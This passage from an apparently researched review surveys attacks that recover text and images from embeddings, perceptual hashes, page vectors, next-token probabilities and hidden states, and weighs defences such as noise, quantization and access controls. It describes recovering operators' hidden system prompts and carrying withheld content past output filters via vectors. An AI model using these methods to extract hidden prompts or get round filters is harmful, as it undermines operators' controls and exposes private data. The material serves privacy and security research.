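The study also shows that picture similarity can be a badly misleading measure of whether a reconstruction reveals identity. On templates from AdaFace, one of the unfamiliar recognizers, the four earlier methods produced faces that matched the right person no more often than chance. Yet three of them reproduced the pixels around the eyes, nose and mouth more closely than GMoE-FTI did. Most aligned portraits look alike in these regions, so a generic face can score well.

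A reconstructed face can pass a face recognizer without looking like the original to a person. *LBFTI*, by Shen, Gan and Xia, shows examples from earlier methods whose features visibly differ from the original's. Their own method draws the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth separately, and 85% of participants in their survey found its results more like the originals than those of earlier methods. The survey only compared methods, so it does not show that a friend would recognize the person. Visual likeness matters less for fooling an automatic identity check than for learning what a stranger looks like.

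Operators can transform templates before storing them, so a thief gets only the transformed version. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) reports that, for one such scheme, the settings that made recognition more accurate also made the transformation easier to reverse. At a strict matching threshold, reversal first succeeded at an intermediate setting, where it worked for 0.83% of face templates.

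### Page images stored as patch vectors

Some document search systems don't extract text from a page. They embed a picture of the page, patch by patch, and store the vectors in reading order. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tested whether someone who obtains only these vectors can redraw the page. The main system in the study stores an average of 1,241 vectors per page, each with 320 numbers.

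The researchers trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages and their vectors, then tested it on 2,000 other pages from eight professional fields. The attacker did not know which embedder the system used, but correctly identified it among 13 public embedders every time, using the vectors of a single page.

They then ran text-recognition software on the redrawn pages. It found 47% of the words on the original pages and 45% of what the researchers call sensitive tokens, meaning numbers, capitalized words and acronyms. In the section of a statistical table that they chose as an illustration, 59 of 60 numbers were right. The other changed from 58 to −53, and a reader could not have spotted the error from the redrawn table alone.

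Of all the studies in this section, this one does the most to rule out invention:

- **Drawing without the vectors.** The same generator recovered only 0.1% of the words when it had no vectors to work from.
- **Guessing from a similar page.** Simply answering with the most similar training page "recovered" 23% of the words, because documents of the same kind share vocabulary. It recovered only 15% of the sensitive tokens, so the 45% is better evidence of a leak than the 47%.
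- **Drawing twice.** Two attempts from the same vectors, with different random starting points, agreed with each other no more than each agreed with the original. If the generator had a habit of inventing the same text, they would have agreed with each other more.

The researchers also used each redrawn page as a search query. The original ranked first among 19,252 pages in 98.4% of searches. They repeated the test with a different embedder, in case the match depended on quirks of the first, and the original ranked first in 97.7%. This search is more a test of faithfulness than a practical attack, since someone who already has a document can find it by embedding it.

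Liu, Zhang and Xiao also tested two low-overhead protections. Pooling merges similar vectors, leaving a third or a ninth as many. Shuffling stores each page's vectors in random order, which does not affect search because the system's scoring ignores order.

| How the vectors are stored | Words recovered | Sensitive tokens recovered | Original page ranked first | Search quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
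| In order | 47.4% | 45.0% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Pooled to a third | 7.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 99.2% |
| Pooled to a ninth | 8.1% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 97.8% |
| Shuffled | 8.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 100% |
| Shuffled, then put back in order by the attacker | 23.1% | 21.2% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Most similar training page, for comparison | 23.4% | 14.6% | 19.9% | – |

Shuffling fails because the embedder computes each vector from the whole page, so the vector keeps traces of its patch's position. A model trained on public pages used those traces to put the vectors back roughly in order. That was enough to identify almost every page, but not to read it well. Whole lines ended up at the wrong height, and the share of words recovered was no higher than for the most similar training page.

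Pooling resisted reconstruction and reduced search quality only slightly. An attacker would have learned more words by looking up a similar public page than by redrawing the original from its pooled vectors. However, the researchers tried to work out where the vectors came from only for shuffled vectors, not pooled ones, and they describe inverting pooled vectors as an open problem. Some information clearly survives pooling. With vectors pooled to a third, the original page typically ranked around 500th out of 19,252, when chance would put it near 9,600th.

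How much leaks also depends on the embedder. With a second embedder, the redrawn page still led to the original 70.2% of the time, but only 7.9% of the words were readable. The smaller training set does not explain the drop in readability, because the first embedder's pages were even easier to read, at 55.5% of words, when the researchers trained on the same smaller set. They could not say which property of the second embedder made the difference. Both embedders build on models from the Qwen family, so other designs might leak more or less. The researchers advise operators to protect stored page vectors as they would the documents.

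### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image that changes little when someone crops or recompresses the image. Platforms use these hashes to find copies of known abusive images without sharing the images themselves. Take It Down, a service of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), lets people report sexual images of themselves from before they were 18. The person's device computes the hash and sends only the hash to the service, which shares it with participating platforms. The service received more than 48,000 reports in 2023.

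A hash is far smaller than any of the embeddings above. PDQ, which Take It Down uses, produces a 256-bit hash. Even a 128-by-128-pixel color image has 393,216 bits before compression, so almost all the detail in a picture reconstructed from a PDQ hash has to come from the generator.

In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, 2024), Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues used modest hardware to reconstruct celebrity portraits from four kinds of hash. They report that the reconstructions resembled the originals in hair color, hair length and face shape, and showed some of the background. They did not test whether anyone could identify the people shown.

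The researchers' numerical evidence is weaker than their examples suggest. They hashed each reconstruction and counted how many bits matched the hash of the original, treating 50% agreement as half the image's features recovered. But the hashes of two unrelated images would agree on about half their bits by chance. Reconstructions from PDQ hashes matched the originals' PDQ hashes on an average of 54.8% of bits. Agreement was higher for some other hashes, but that may be because portraits have similar compositions, and the researchers did not compare the reconstructions with portraits of other people.

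In the preprint *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion about three of the four hashes. Inversion failed on a varied collection of pictures. It partly worked on portraits and handwritten digits, but only for PhotoDNA, which has the longest hash of the three at 1,152 bits, and the recovered faces could not be used to recognize the originals. The researchers attribute the partial success to how similar the images in those collections are, which pulls the output toward what all the training images have in common. If so, much of the likeness in a reconstructed portrait is plausible but invented. The two teams used different methods, which may explain part of the disagreement.

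Neither study supports the strongest claims about hashes. Take It Down's website told users in 2023 that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. Hawkes and colleagues call this "fundamentally wrong" and say they wrote to NCMEC twice that year without a reply. Their portraits suggest that a hash can reveal rough features when the attacker already knows what kind of picture it came from, but they don't show that a hash can expose the person in the picture.

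The researchers recommend treating hashes almost as carefully as the images. They also suggest that services match hashes using private set intersection, cryptographic methods that let two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. A platform would then learn the hash of a reported image only if it already had a copy. The researchers had not yet built a version suited to checking a few reported hashes against billions of stored images.

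Their advice to users is more debatable. They suggest that people might report only images that are already online or likely to appear soon. Someone facing a threat of exposure could still report under that advice, but others may not know that an image is about to spread, and if they wait, they lose the chance to block it in advance. Without evidence that a hash can identify anyone, that loss could easily outweigh the risk of reporting.

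## Whether an embedding tells its recipient anything a filter would withhold

Recovering a text from its embedding does not always reveal anything. A customer who embeds a letter and then inverts the vector gets back a letter they already had. A vector gets content past a filter only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. A filter withholds some content from a person.
2. The person receives a vector computed from a text or image that includes the content.
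3. The person can recover the content, or a sensitive part of it, with the access they have.
4. The person did not already have the content.

Nearly all the research on inversion and probing is about only recovering information from embeddings. Whether anyone would learn something new this way from a real service depends on what the service releases and to whom.

The kind of filter also matters, because a guardrail checks the content, while an access control checks who is asking for it. In a post on its security blog, AWS warns customers not to rely on guardrails for data security, because guardrails "do not use identity as a signal". By itself, a guardrail that removes patients' names would remove them for a patient's own doctor as well as for a stranger. A vector could carry content past either kind of filter, but only the guardrail is directly relevant to whether platforms should exempt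 embeddings from their output filters.

### Users who embed their own text

A user who embeds a text already has it, even on a platform that doesn't check the input. Morris, Zhao and colleagues make the same point about chat models in *Language Model Inversion* (2023), calling it "pointless" in most contexts to ask whether a model's output reveals the prompt, since whoever ran the model usually supplied it.

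A vector can make some facts about a text easier to extract. A probe might predict the sex of the text's author, which the user may not have known. But the user could also train a classifier on the text itself, so withholding the vector would protect very little. A platform that doesn't want to help someone build a search engine for terrorist propaganda can check the text before embedding it and refuse.

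This is the ordinary use of an embedding endpoint, and presumably the one the platforms had in mind when they exempted vectors from filtering. For these requests, the exemption reveals nothing that a filter would withhold.

### People who receive vectors of other people's documents

Other recipients never had the text. A contractor hired to improve a company's search system might receive a million vectors but none of the documents. An employee might have permission to query a vector database but not to open the files it indexes. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in retrieval-augmented generation, identifies unauthorized internal users and people who use the finished chatbot as the two main groups to whom these systems leak data.

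An access control usually withholds the text in such cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that access controls on a text "do nothing for the vector", so a vector database needs its own permissions. The warning applies mainly to companies that store vectors apart from the documents. In pgvector, which adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, the usual permissions also cover the vectors, down to individual rows.

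Inversion may also be unnecessary, since *SoK* notes that badly configured permissions can expose the stored passages of text as well as their embeddings.

Published examples suggest what a recipient who has only the vectors might learn. Zhang and colleagues inverted the embedding of an Enron email congratulating a coworker on a promotion to "MD". The reconstruction was garbled, but it kept the congratulations, the promotion and the title. Huang and colleagues tried their stand-in method on the opening sentences of intensive-care notes, assuming that 4,000 documents had leaked with their vectors. In the examples they published, the method recovered nearly the whole sentence, including the medical details. The notes were already de-identified, so the examples show medical information leaking but not patients' identities.

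The same conditions could in principle hold for dangerous content. If a company restricted access to a collection of weapon designs but gave a contractor the vectors, the contractor would probably learn each document's subject but not how to build anything. Inversion works best on short texts and often gets figures wrong, while instructions can run to many pages and may fail if one quantity is wrong. A private fact, such as a named person's diagnosis, can fit in a few words. Leaks through vectors therefore threaten privacy more than they spread dangerous knowledge.

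### A hospital search service that redacts names

An embedding can conflict with a filter more directly when a service redacts the text it displays. Suppose doctors and researchers use the same service to search a hospital's patient notes. Doctors see the full notes, but a filter replaces patients' names before the text reaches researchers. One note begins "Maria Keller, 58, admitted with chest pain", and a researcher sees "[NAME], 58, admitted with chest pain".

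Products that do this already exist. Databricks, whose guardrails do not cover embedding endpoints, offers one for the responses of chat models.

The vector could reveal the name only if the hospital embeds the original note and redacts just the displayed text. The vector then represents a text that includes "Maria Keller". If the hospital redacts each note before embedding it, the name never enters the vector.

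The researcher also has to receive the vector. An ordinary search service returns only documents, but the hospital might provide the vectors too, for instance to let researchers group similar patients. The table shows how the outcome depends on these choices.

| Recipient | What they receive | Does the filter withhold the name? | Does the vector come from text with the name? | Could the vector reveal the name to them? |
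|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Full notes and their vectors | No | Yes | No, the doctor already has it |
| Researcher | Redacted notes only | Yes | No vector | No |
| Researcher | Redacted notes, and vectors of the redacted notes | Yes | No | No |
| Researcher | Redacted notes, and vectors of the full notes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the name is recoverable |

Recovery rates matter only for the researcher who receives vectors of the full notes. The best evidence that names are recoverable still comes from Vec2Text, which recovered 89% of full names in shortened patient notes.

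More recently, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) had less success in *Ghost Vectors* when they ran the released Vec2Text model on the vectors of 1,000 synthetic clinical records. They had added abbreviations and other noise to make the records more realistic.

| Detail in the record | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Gender | 73.4% |
| Patient's first name | 65.0% |
| Patient's last name | 49.9% |
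| Diagnosis | 28.0% |
| Physician's name | 6.2% |
| Drug | 3.4% |
| Date of birth | 0% |
| Medical record number | 0% |

The surnames did not come from lucky guesses. When the researchers gave the model 200 random vectors, 42% of its outputs contained a person's name, but none of those names matched a patient's surname. If our hospital's notes were similar to these records, a researcher with 1,000 vectors could recover about 500 surnames.

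On 100 real intensive-care notes, the same model recovered almost nothing, with a ROUGE-L score below 1 out of 100. After the researchers retrained it on medical text and had it search more widely, the score rose to 23 on held-out notes. They blame the poor initial result on the mismatch between the model's training data and doctors' shorthand. Length may also have contributed, since Vec2Text's 89% was for notes cut to 32 tokens. A hospital could not safely assume that an attacker would use the unadapted model.

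The obvious remedy is to redact texts before embedding them, but this can make the vectors less useful. When Tsai and colleagues used a Microsoft service to replace personal details with asterisks, the score on STS12, a test of how well embeddings capture the similarity of two sentences, fell from 74% to 59%. The score on FiQA, which uses financial questions, fell from 33% to 21%. Neither collection resembles hospital notes, and they were arguing for a rival method of their own. Still, a loss that large might persuade a hospital to embed the original notes.

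AWS documents both designs for customers of its Bedrock service. One redacts sensitive data before storing it in the vector database. The other stores it unredacted and limits what each person can retrieve by role. AWS recommends the second design for settings such as healthcare, where doctors need more detail than other staff, but it protects the names only if the role limits also cover the vectors. According to *SoK*, no research has examined how redaction and database access controls work together.

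### Language models that expose internal numbers

A chat service can expose lists of numbers other than embeddings, including its language model's hidden states. The model uses the last hidden state to estimate the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. Some services return a few of these probabilities to developers. A text filter can check the model's answer but not these numbers.

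As with embeddings, a user who wrote the whole prompt learns nothing by recovering it. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes two people who would learn something from it. One is the user of a web service whose operator puts hidden instructions, called a "system prompt", before the user's message. The other is a participant in a shared computing arrangement who sees output generated from someone else's prompt.

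#### Next-token probabilities

Morris, Zhao and colleagues tested how much of a prompt can be recovered from the probabilities a language model produces after it. They ran prompts through Meta's Llama 2, which gives a probability for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and trained an inverter to reconstruct the prompt from those probabilities. The inverter reproduced 27% of new prompts exactly and had an F1 score of 78. For the chat version of Llama 2, it reproduced 23% exactly.

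The inverter was weak on names, and it reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. It also needed almost the whole list of probabilities, including those for very unlikely tokens. A service that shows only the top few directly reveals less, although the researchers found that some interfaces let a persistent user work out the rest.

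In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities from many successive tokens of the answer instead of only the first. This raised exact recovery of prompts to 51% for Llama 2's chat version, and to 60% for prompts about programming. For the newer Llama 3 Instruct, the rate on general prompts was 33%.

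The extra tokens help partly because models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable after the model wrote "fear". Some of the information therefore also reaches the user through the text, which an output filter has already checked and allowed. An earlier method that used only the text of the answers recovered 21% of the same prompts exactly.

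The high rates are for prompts like those users write themselves. System prompts, which operators try to hide, were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues' inverter had BLEU scores of 8 and 11 on two collections of system prompts, compared with 79 on ordinary prompts. After further training on 50 examples from each collection, its F1 scores were 51 and 44, so a user might learn roughly what the hidden instructions were about.

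*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes using such outputs to extract part of a model. OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces afterward. The paper was not about recovering prompts.

#### Hidden states

Hidden states preserve more. A function is injective if it never gives the same result for two different inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the function from prompts to hidden states almost always has this property in standard language models. The argument goes roughly as follows:

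1. Take two different prompts, s and s′. Let θ stand for all the model's adjustable parameters, and let r be the hidden state at a prompt's last token. The squared distance between the two states is h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|².
2. Because the model consists of smooth operations, h is an analytic function. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only at exceptional values, as (θ − 1)² is zero only at θ = 1.
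3. The researchers construct one set of parameters for which the two states differ, so h is not zero everywhere.
4. Developers start training from random parameters, which have zero probability of landing on an exceptional value. The researchers show that ordinary training steps do not change this.

The theorem shows that the states differ, but not by how much, so rounding could erase the difference. To check, the researchers compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs in all, and found no two the same.

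The theorem that one hidden state can identify any prompt treats the state's numbers as exact, with unlimited decimal places. It therefore doesn't conflict with the fact that a vector of 1,536 numbers, stored at ordinary computer precision, has too few bits for a long document. The theorem also covers only language models that process text from left to right, while many embedders work differently.

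Each prompt has its own hidden state, but that alone does not provide a practical way to find the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' method recovers the prompt from left to right, using the hidden state at every token. Recovering it from the last state alone would be closer to inverting an embedding, but they left that to future work. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the method also requires the weights (learned parameters) of the layers between the input and the observed states. Outsiders cannot get these weights if the model's developer keeps them private.

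Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Their method also needs the model's weights. It recovered names and other content-bearing words almost perfectly, and most of its errors were in common function words, which matter less for privacy.

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) worked with larger models and much longer texts. They also trained an inverter for attackers who lack the model's weights but can collect hidden states for their own texts.

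| Study | Text recovered | What the recipient has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | 100 prompts of 20 tokens (GPT-2) | Weights and a state for every token | 100% of tokens |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | 200 prompts of 10 tokens (GPT-2) | Weights and a state for every token | 97.5% of prompts exactly |
| Dong and colleagues | One medical prompt of 4,112 tokens (Llama 3) | Weights and states from a middle layer | F1 of 87 |
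| Dong and colleagues | Prompts of about 1,000 tokens | States, and an inverter trained on similar texts | F1 of 82 |

Dong and colleagues' 4,112-token prompt is far longer than anything Vec2Text recovered, but they had thousands of vectors to work from, while Vec2Text had one. Results also depend on the text. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) reports that one inversion method, applied to GPT-2, recovered every token of clinical notes that followed a template, but only 63% of tokens in Wikipedia text.

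Few customers receive hidden states. Dong and colleagues consider two recipients that would, a server that runs some of a model's layers for someone else and an outside auditor who examines hidden states for signs of jailbreaks or factual errors. An auditor who gets the states but not the prompts could reconstruct what users had written, which is the text the operator meant to withhold. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that data protection rules should treat them like the prompt. That is reasonable for recipients who have the model's weights, but the theorem alone does not show that everyone else could read the states.

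#### Prompts and blocked answers

All these methods are designed to recover the input. In split inference, where a user's device runs the first layers of a model and a server runs the rest, the input is the only secret. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) explains that the server doesn't need to reconstruct the answer because it generates the answer itself.

Recovering a prompt is different from obtaining an answer that a safety measure withheld. When a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, it never writes the explanation, so there is no finished text to reconstruct. The text does exist when an output filter blocks an answer the model has already written, but none of these studies tried to recover one, and their success rates for prompts do not show how often anyone could.

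### The missing end-to-end test

No known study has used an embedding or a model's internal numbers to recover content that a deployed filter had blocked. The idea that unfiltered vectors can bypass a filter is an inference from two separate findings. Platforms document that they don't check vectors, and researchers have recovered names from vectors they made themselves. Nobody has shown both in one working service, so it is unclear how often services withhold text from people but give them its vectors.

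*Ghost Vectors* comes closest to answering this question, but it studies deletion instead of filtering. When a user deletes a record, many vector databases only mark it as deleted and leave the vector on disk. Chakraborttii and colleagues put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into ChromaDB, a vector database, and deleted 500 through its normal interface. The interface then correctly returned nothing for those records, but the researchers found all 500 vectors in the database's files.

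Vec2Text, run on the vectors, produced text that partly overlapped the original wording, with an average ROUGE-L of 21. A separate test on biographies of living people recovered 25.5% of the names. Some of that information might have come from similar records still in the database, so a further test was limited to the 50 deleted records with the most distinctive details. It recovered at least one correct detail, such as a name or a place, from nine of them.

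This satisfies most of the conditions for a leak. The system withheld the records, and the researchers recovered parts of them from the records' vectors. But the attacker in this study reads the database's files directly, as a dishonest administrator or someone with a stolen backup could. An output filter on embeddings would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker never sends a request for the filter to check.

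## Which defences reduce recovery and what they cost

An output filter cannot protect vectors that someone copies from a database's files. An operator has three other options: change each vector before storing it, limit who can read it, or check the text before embedding it. A good defence makes the text much harder to recover, keeps search results nearly as accurate, and works even against an attacker who knows about it.

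Some defenses fail that last test immediately. In one proposal, the owner multiplies every vector by a secret number. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each vector to a standard length.

### Adding random noise

The simplest change is to add a small random amount to each number in the vector:

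noisy vector = φ(x) + λ × ε

Here φ(x) is the embedding of text x, and ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The operator chooses λ, which sets the amount of noise.

Morris and colleagues tested this on GTR-base, using texts of up to 32 tokens and ten rounds of Vec2Text. They measured search quality by NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

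| Noise level λ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Recovery (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The best level was 0.01, which lowered BLEU by 87% and search quality by only 2%. (The paper's text attributes a 10% drop in BLEU to a noise level of 0.1, but its table shows that drop at 0.001.)

Geometry helps explain why noise affects inversion so much more than search. Noise at 0.01 moves a vector of length 1 with 768 numbers, as many as GTR-base returns, by about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28. Most of that movement is in directions unrelated to any particular query, so the vector's similarity to a query typically changes by only about 0.01. Inversion depends on finer distinctions. A guess with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target, like the one that got Nabo Gass's birthday and birthplace wrong, is only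 0.14 away from it, so the noise is about twice as large as the difference Vec2Text has to correct.

Seputis and colleagues repeated the experiment on five text collections and found the same pattern, again with the best results at a noise level of 0.01. They caution that operators have to choose the level carefully, because slightly too much noise can ruin search.

Both teams used an inversion model trained only on clean vectors. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that training on noisy vectors might improve recovery. They also warned that even when the BLEU score is low, someone could still infer broader facts, such as the area of medicine a note concerns.

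Zhang and colleagues then tested their own method, which doesn't use a trained inverter that noise could disrupt. It recovered about as much as it did from clean vectors at noise levels of 0.001 and 0.01, but not at 0.1. Noise at 0.1 also makes search useless, according to figures they took from Morris and colleagues. They concluded that noise is not an effective defense against their method, which mainly recovers the gist of a text.

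### An attacker who expects the noise

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of an informed attacker. The attacker knows that the operator adds normally distributed noise and roughly how much. The attacker can also submit texts to the embedder, but gets back only noisy vectors. The attack first estimates the original vector from each noisy one, then runs a version of Vec2Text on the estimate.

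The researchers tested it with noise at 0.01 on texts of up to 32 tokens, using GTR-base and another open embedder, GTE-base.

| Attack | GTR-base: BLEU | GTR-base: F1 | GTE-base: BLEU | GTE-base: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text on clean vectors, for comparison | 62.5 | 86.6 | 43.9 | 76.2 |
| Vec2Text trained on clean vectors | 13.5 | 50.1 | 8.5 | 32.2 |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 58.1 | 12.5 | 39.6 |
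| Noise reduced first | 48.8 | 77.2 | 31.5 | 63.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 1.3 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 11.9 |

Training Vec2Text on noisy vectors improved recovery only slightly, but reducing the noise first restored 78% of the clean BLEU score for GTR-base and 72% for GTE-base. Even the uninformed attacker reached an F1 of 50 for GTR-base, so about half the words were still recoverable despite the low BLEU score.

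Varying the amount of noise would not help much. The attack was trained at a noise level of 0.01, but still achieved a BLEU score of 49 at 0.005 and 40 at 0.02. It also worked on unfamiliar material, scoring 49 on medical exam questions, compared with 67 when the vectors were clean. On news articles it scored only 8, but it scored only 10 with clean vectors.

Wang and colleagues did not report exact matches, count recovered names or measure search quality. The highest noise level they tested was 0.02, and Morris and colleagues tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1. A level in that range may defeat an informed attacker without ruining search, but neither study looked for one.

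Zhang and colleagues reported that their method reached F1 scores of 50 to 60 on web passages and lost little to moderate noise, but Wang and colleagues measured scores of 12 to 19 for the same method, depending on the texts and the embedder. The two studies used different texts, which may explain part of the gap. The case against noise as a defence no longer depends on this method, because Wang and colleagues' own attack recovers much more.

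*BeamClean* (Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a related case, where a user adds noise to each token's vector before sending it to a language model on a server. The attack estimates the noise and the text together, without access to the software that added the noise.

### Storing each number with fewer bits

Quantization means storing each number in a vector with fewer bits. Going from the usual 32 bits to 8 reduces the number of possible values from more than four billion to 256. Seputis and colleagues tested 8-bit quantization as an alternative to noise because it doesn't require the operator to choose a noise level.

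In one version, the software scales each vector v so that its largest number becomes 127, then rounds every number to the nearest integer. It reverses the scaling when it needs the vector for a search:

stored number = round(127 × v / max(v))

restored number = stored number × max(v) / 127

The toy cat vector (0.8, 0.6) would be stored as (127, 95) and restored as about (0.8, 0.598). A second version spreads the 256 available values between the vector's smallest and largest numbers. The two versions gave almost the same results, so the table shows only the first.

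| Collection | Search quality before | Search quality after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA (financial questions and answers) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (medical texts) | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora (questions) | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact (scientific texts) | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

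Quantization lowered the BLEU score of the recovered text by 57% to 68% on four of the collections, but by only 24% on Quora questions. Search quality fell by at most 2%. Quantization also cuts storage to a quarter, so it would save most operators money.

The drop in BLEU is surprisingly large for such small rounding errors. If the largest number in a GTR-base vector is about 0.15, rounding changes each number by at most 0.0006, yet random noise of 0.001 lowered BLEU by only 10% in Morris and colleagues' test. Seputis and colleagues argue that rounding mainly damages the fine detail that inversion needs, but this does not explain why rounding did more harm than larger random changes. They cite an earlier study in which Zhuang and colleagues found that other kinds of quantization also hindered Vec2Text without harming search.

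Quantized vectors also have more than enough capacity to encode the text. A vector of 768 8-bit numbers holds 6,144 bits, and a 32-token sentence needs about 480. Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker could train an inverter specifically for quantized vectors, but they did not test one. Given the results for noise, operators should not assume that quantization would withstand an attacker who expects it.

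### Aiming noise at sensitive words

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that an output reveals only a limited amount about the input behind it. Software that provides it adds enough randomness that two inputs could plausibly have produced the same output. In the version researchers use for embeddings, the following holds for any two vectors x and x′ and any set of outputs O:

Pr[M(x) is in O] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) is in O]

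M is the procedure that adds the noise, and d is the distance between the two vectors. The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how much the output can reveal. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

Suppose ε is 5 and all vectors have length 1 before the noise. Two sentences with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are 0.14 apart, so no output can be more than about twice as likely for one as for the other. Two unrelated sentences with a cosine similarity of 0 are 1.41 apart, so the limit rises to about 1,200 times. The guarantee therefore protects small differences, such as which of two names a sentence contains, much better than the topic. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the software adds noise.

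Most methods of this kind add equal noise to every number in the vector. Tsai and colleagues instead direct the noise at a concept that the owner of the data wants to protect:

1. The owner lists sensitive words, such as the names of diseases.
2. Software embeds sentences that contain those words and the same sentences without them. It learns which numbers in the vectors best distinguish the two groups.
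3. It adds more noise to those numbers and less to the others.

The researchers ran Vec2Text on the protected vectors and measured how many sensitive words it recovered. The usefulness score measures sentence similarity on STS12 and search quality on FiQA.

| Collection and privacy budget | Sensitive words recovered, even noise | Sensitive words recovered, aimed noise | Usefulness, even noise | Usefulness, aimed noise |
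|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS12, ε = 20 | 38.2% | 37.0% | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| STS12, ε = 10 | 22.3% | 19.3% | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| FiQA, ε = 20 | 55.7% | 53.4% | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| FiQA, ε = 10 | 35.2% | 31.6% | 21.7 | 23.5 |

Without noise, Vec2Text recovered 60.1% of the sensitive words in STS12 and 77.4% of those in FiQA, and the vectors' usefulness scores were 74.3 and 33.6. At ε = 20, the vectors were almost as useful, but Vec2Text still recovered more than half as many sensitive words as it did without noise. At ε = 10, targeted noise cut recovery by more than half but reduced FiQA's search quality by 30%.

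Aiming the noise helped only a little on these collections. The paper's text overstates the advantage on STS12. It says evenly spread noise achieved "only a 22% reduction" in leakage, but the paper's table shows that leakage fell to 22%. The advantage was clearer for some details in notes from critical-care patients. At ε = 10, recovery of words for a patient's sex fell from 88% to 43% with evenly spread noise and to 28% with aimed noise. Recovery of diseases fell from 70% to 23% with evenly spread noise and to 18% with aimed noise.

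How well a defense appears to work also depends on the attack. On STS12 at ε = 10, aimed noise reduced Vec2Text's recovery from 60% to 19%. Recovery by a small classifier that only predicts which words are present fell from 53% to 30%, so the classifier recovered more than Vec2Text from the protected vectors. A defense tested only against Vec2Text may look more effective than it is, much as TrustCLIP did with different image inverters.

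Protecting one word also partly protects related ones. When Tsai and colleagues targeted particular weekdays, recovery of those words fell by 76%, recovery of similar words by 46%, and recovery of unrelated words by 12%. They acknowledge that sensitive details the owner forgets to list may therefore get little protection.

The formal guarantee has the same weakness. Tsai and colleagues describe it as comparable to the guarantee for even noise, up to constant factors, but those factors can be large. In their design, a number in the embedding that the software rates as entirely irrelevant to the concept gets about a thousandth of the noise it would get with even noise. If two texts have embeddings that differ only in such numbers, the exponent in their guarantee is about 1,000 times larger, so the guarantee means almost nothing for them.

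Their main experiments do not include an attacker who first tries to remove the noise. The guarantee still applies to such an attacker, but at these settings it is too loose to ensure that recovery would stay as low as the table shows.

### Limiting who can read the vectors

Access controls keep people without permission from receiving a vector, so the quality of their inversion software does not matter. The controls do not make the vector harder to invert for anyone who has it, and search works as well as before for people with permission.

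OWASP recommends permission checks and strict separation of different groups' data within a shared database. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns that vector databases may lack strong access controls, encryption of stored data, and logs of who has read what. Neither organization measures how often these protections fail.

Vectors need the same permissions as the documents, unless the operator has reason to think the vectors are safe. Those permissions also have to cover every copy, including leftovers like the deleted records that Chakraborttii and colleagues found in ChromaDB's files.

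Encrypting stored embeddings makes them unreadable to a thief who steals the disk or a backup without the key. However, an ordinary database has to decrypt the embeddings to search them, so a dishonest host could read them then.

Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. It suits embeddings because cosine similarity requires only multiplication and addition when all vectors have length 1. A host could compute the similarity of 0.96 between the toy cat and kitten vectors without seeing the vectors or the result, which the customer would decrypt. Donggyu Kim, Garam Lee and Sungwoo Oh proposed such a method for text embeddings in 2022.

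Searching encrypted vectors should be nearly as accurate as an ordinary search, but it takes much more computing power. The encryption protects the vectors from the host and from thieves, but not from people who hold the key.

Private information retrieval is a family of cryptographic methods that let a user fetch a record without the host learning which one. In an ordinary search, for example, the host could learn that a lawyer is looking for documents about a particular merger. These methods don't hide the stored data from the host, so by themselves they would not stop it from inverting the vectors in its database.

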